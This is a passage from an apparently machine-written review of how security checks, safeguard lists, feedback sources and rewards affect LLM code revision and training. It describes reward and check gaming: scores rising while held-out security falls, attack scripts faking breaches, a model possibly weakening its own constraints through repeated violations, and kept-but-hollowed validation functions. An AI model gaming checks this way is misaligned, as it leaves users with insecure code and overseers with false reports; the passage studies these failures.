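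With 96 chains, the claim rests on a comparison of 20 degraded chains with 12. If the gate had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in six. Comparing the same program and instruction under both conditions would be a stronger test, but the paper gives only totals.

The latent rates may come from even fewer chains. All seven also correspond to whole numbers of chains out of 48. If the reviewer had read 96 chains, all seven counts would have to be even, which would happen by chance roughly 1 time in 128. With 48 chains, the comparison is 10 against 6, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about two times in five.

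Chen and colleagues' figures don't support their suggestion that the model may treat a clean scan as proof of safety and attempt larger refactorings. The model changed slightly less code with the scanner gate than with no protection. The loop with both gates also scanned every revision, yet its latent rate was the same as with no protection. The highest rate came from the test gate, which didn't use a scanner.

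A gate could also raise the latent rate simply by removing the visible flaws, which leaves more room for invisible ones. This effect should be small. Without protection, only 3.8% of revisions increased the Semgrep count. Replacing those with fresh attempts would make every other kind of revision about 4% more common, which would take the latent rate from 12.5% to about 13%. (The effect would be larger if the gate also rejected revisions for minor findings.)

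The comparison provides no evidence that a scanner gate reduces latent degradation, but it is too small to show that the gate increases degradation. Removing the scanner would be a mistake because it still stops the flaws it can detect.

### Listing what a revision must keep

SCAFFOLD-CEGIS adds a list of safeguards to the usual checks. One round works like this:

1. The system lists the program's security-critical elements. It looks for function names that begin with `validate_`, `sanitize_` or `auth`. It also traces backwards from dangerous operations, such as running an SQL command or opening a file, to find guards with less obvious names, such as `isSafePath`. Finally, it records defensive patterns and general rules, for example that every database query must be parameterised.
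2. The model writes a revision, with the list as a constraint.
3. The gate runs its four checks: tests, scanner findings, size of the change, and the list. Losing a critical item means rejection, losing a high-priority one means another attempt, and losing a minor one brings only a warning.
4. After a rejection, the model gets a report of what failed and where. Repeated failures become standing advice, such as not deleting functions with "validate" in their names.
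5. If the attempts run out, the program stays as it was and the loop moves on to the next request.

The function list caught the deleted validation, the recorded patterns caught the emptied exception handler, and the rules caught the permission bypass.

With this system, latent degradation fell to 2.1%. The paper's conclusion compares that with the scanner gate's 20.8%, but the fairer comparison is with the 12.5% under no protection. That difference is unlikely to be chance if each condition had 96 chains (2 degraded against 12), but it could be if each had 48 (1 against 6).

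With SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, however, the model completed only 77% of the requested revisions. A program that changes less has fewer chances to get worse, but that can't fully explain the low latent rate, because the loop with both ordinary gates changed a third less code than SCAFFOLD-CEGIS and had six times its latent rate.

#### What each part adds

Chen and colleagues also ran the system with some of its parts removed:

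| Parts in use | Chains with more Semgrep findings | Revisions completed | Retries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 100% | – |
| List only | 2.5% | 100% | – |
| Gate only | 0% | 72.4% | 20.8% |
| List and gate | 0% | 66.2% | 23.2% |
| List, gate and failure reports | 0% | 77.1% | 52.7% |

The list reduced degradation even when it served only as advice and the system rejected nothing. The gate eliminated the remaining degradation but rejected more than a quarter of the revisions. Telling the model why it had failed more than doubled the success rate of retries and recovered some of the rejected revisions.

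But the table has no latent rates, so it can't show which part prevented latent degradation. The list is the most likely candidate, since tests and a scanner alone left the rate at 12.5%, but the full system also added the failure reports and a limit on the size of changes, and either could have contributed. This experiment also seems to have been smaller, because the three completion rates below 100% each match a whole number of revisions out of 210, which would be 21 chains of ten rounds.

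#### Safeguards that are present but don't work

A gate that checks for listed safeguards can confirm that they are still there, but not always that they work. If a revision kept the name and parameters of `validate_user_input` but made it accept everything, a check of the function's signature would still pass.

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation*, found similar mismatches in newly written programs. Some programs appeared to follow the relevant security principle but did not block the exploit, while others blocked it by an unexpected method. If revisions were checked against a list of expected safeguards, the check could wrongly accept the first kind of program and wrongly reject the second.

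The list of constraints can also weaken over time. Minor items expire after five or ten rounds if the code they protect no longer appears. If revisions repeatedly violate an item and the system eventually accepts the change, it can downgrade that item to a warning. This avoids blocking legitimate redesigns, but in a long loop a model could weaken its own constraints by repeatedly violating them. Ten rounds are probably too few to show whether this happens.

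### Improving the score without improving the code

A security check can also supply feedback for the next revision. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini revise its solutions to the 119 CWEval tasks over five rounds, with one of four sources of feedback:

- CodeQL's findings.
- A language model that reads the source code and judges whether it is secure.
- A language model that writes attack tests, including the output a safe program should give.
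- FALCON, the team's own system, in which a language model writes attack scripts without stating what should happen. The system runs them and looks for signs of a breach in the record of what the program did.

For SQL injection, FALCON checks whether the attacker's text appears in the command sent to the database and not in a separate parameter. That would catch the concatenated lookup function however the code assembled the string. FALCON also discards scripts that fake a breach, for example by replacing the function they claim to attack. In a later experiment on full repositories, it discarded 11% of 24,515 scripts for reasons like this.

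The next table compares each source's own estimate of progress with the change in working and secure programs on CWEval's hidden tests, in percentage points:

| Source of feedback | Gain by its own verdict | Gain on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Model reads the code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Model writes attack tests | +11.8 | −1.7 |

CodeQL's feedback produced a small improvement that held up in an independent test. This is mildly reassuring about the earlier experiments in which one scanner both guided the repairs and scored them. When a model read the code instead, its assessments showed a much larger gain, but the independent test showed no overall improvement. The score rose from 64% to 88% on Python tasks but fell from 67% to 48% on C++ tasks.

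FALCON's advantage was much smaller in full repositories. It raised the share of tasks that met the security criteria from 20.3% to 25.3% with GPT-5.4, averaged over three coding agents. Five to ten scripts per function cannot cover all the routes that a large codebase gives an attacker.

Fixing one flaw can also create another. Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, tried to remove common weaknesses from code generated by five models. They eliminated SQL injection, but some fixes introduced new weaknesses. The most common was faulty input validation (CWE-20), often in code the model had added to validate input. A security check should therefore compare all findings before and after a repair, not just confirm that the reported flaw is gone.

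In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap between passing a scanner and being secure. They re-examined three published techniques for making models write safer code and concluded that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. Of the outputs that counted as secure, 37% to 60% did not work.

The multiple partly reflects a strict standard. A program counted as secure and working only if two analysers, a GPT-4o reviewer and the unit tests all passed it, so a single false alarm failed it. Language models raised many false alarms in the hand-checked sample that Dai and colleagues published. The number of broken programs is harder to dismiss, and is a good reason to require any check in the loop to test function and security together.

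### A security filter in self-training

In self-refinement, a flaw that the scanner misses stays in the program. An imperfect scanner might still make the model's code more secure in self-training, because it checks thousands of programs and only has to accept secure ones more often than insecure ones.

Suppose 60% of a model's programs are secure and a scanner with CodeQL's error rates filters the training data. The scanner accepts 82% of secure programs and 66% of insecure ones. The secure share would rise to about 81% after five rounds, according to the earlier selection formula.

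That assumes the scanner's misses are random, but a static analyser applies fixed rules, so it usually misses the same kind of flaw every time. If it always catches one third of the insecure programs and never the other two thirds, and its false alarms are just as consistent, the secure share rises to 65% in the first round and stays there. Later rounds only train the model to write the insecure code that the scanner accepts.

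### Security rewards and held-out tests

No published experiment has tested this kind of filter over repeated rounds of self-training, but three projects from 2026 added a security term to the reinforcement learning reward.

*SecureCodeRL* bases 60% of its reward on functionality and 40% on a clean result from Bandit, a Python security scanner. Every program in its 20-prompt pilot scanned clean, so the pilot can't show whether the security term helped. Even a version of the model that wrote valid Python for only 15% of the prompts got a perfect security score.

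Wu, Du and colleagues trained three models with a reward from SecCoderX, their system, which uses a language model trained to detect vulnerabilities. They evaluated the results on two benchmarks that the reward did not use. The score is the average functionality of the programs, with insecure programs counting as zero:

| Model | CyberSecEval, before and after | CWEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|
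| Code Llama (7B) | 21.0% → 25.8% | 19.0% → 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (3B) | 26.5% → 29.5% | 30.4% → 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 32.0% → 37.3% | 32.9% → 34.3% |

The paper's headline improvement of about 10% is relative, and amounts to two to three and a half percentage points when averaged over the two benchmarks. The gains are also less convincing on CWEval, which runs functional tests and real attacks, than on CyberSecEval, where a language model graded functionality. Changes on CWEval range from a loss equivalent to about one task to a gain of about five.

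The security term seems to account for most of the modest improvement. The larger Qwen model averaged 32.5% over the two benchmarks before training, 33.2% after training without the term, and 35.8% after training with it. The term also lowered the average functionality score by 3.4 points, so the net gain came from making more programs secure, which outweighed the loss in functionality.

Le and colleagues compared security rewards directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder on 655 tasks, with half the reward for passing functional tests and half for security, and used three random seeds for each setting. The benchmark's own functional and security tests, which no reward used, then graded the models on 164 other tasks:

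| Security reward | Working and secure (3B) | Working and secure (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis (REAL) | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned security score (SecCodePRM) | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Both of the above | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |

Averaging FALCON with either of the other rewards did even better, reaching 52% to 57% with the smaller model and 71% to 77% with the larger one. The weaker rewards evidently provide some useful guidance when combined with evidence from real attacks. REAL comes from *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), which acknowledges that its detectors rely on approximations and don't cover every weakness class.

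No model was trained on functional tests alone, so these results show how the security rewards rank against one another but not how much any of them adds to ordinary test-based training.

#### When the reward keeps rising

None of the three projects repeated the full cycle of generating programs, filtering them and retraining on the result. *SecureCodeRL* continued training one model from an earlier checkpoint, but the security scores were identical throughout. Song and colleagues ran five-round loops without a security filter.

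Reinforcement learning is still closer to repeated self-training than a single round of fine-tuning is, because the model keeps writing new programs as its weights change. With the smaller Qwen model, both the static-analysis reward and the learned reward kept rising during training, but the share of working and secure programs on the held-out tasks eventually fell, so tracking the reward alone would not have revealed the decline.

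FALCON did better, but it has a similar weakness. To save time, Le and colleagues wrote one set of attack scripts for each task before training and reused it throughout. They warn that the model may learn to resist those particular attacks. Over several rounds of self-training, developers would probably need to write new attacks against each new model and keep a separate set out of training to test whether security was improving.
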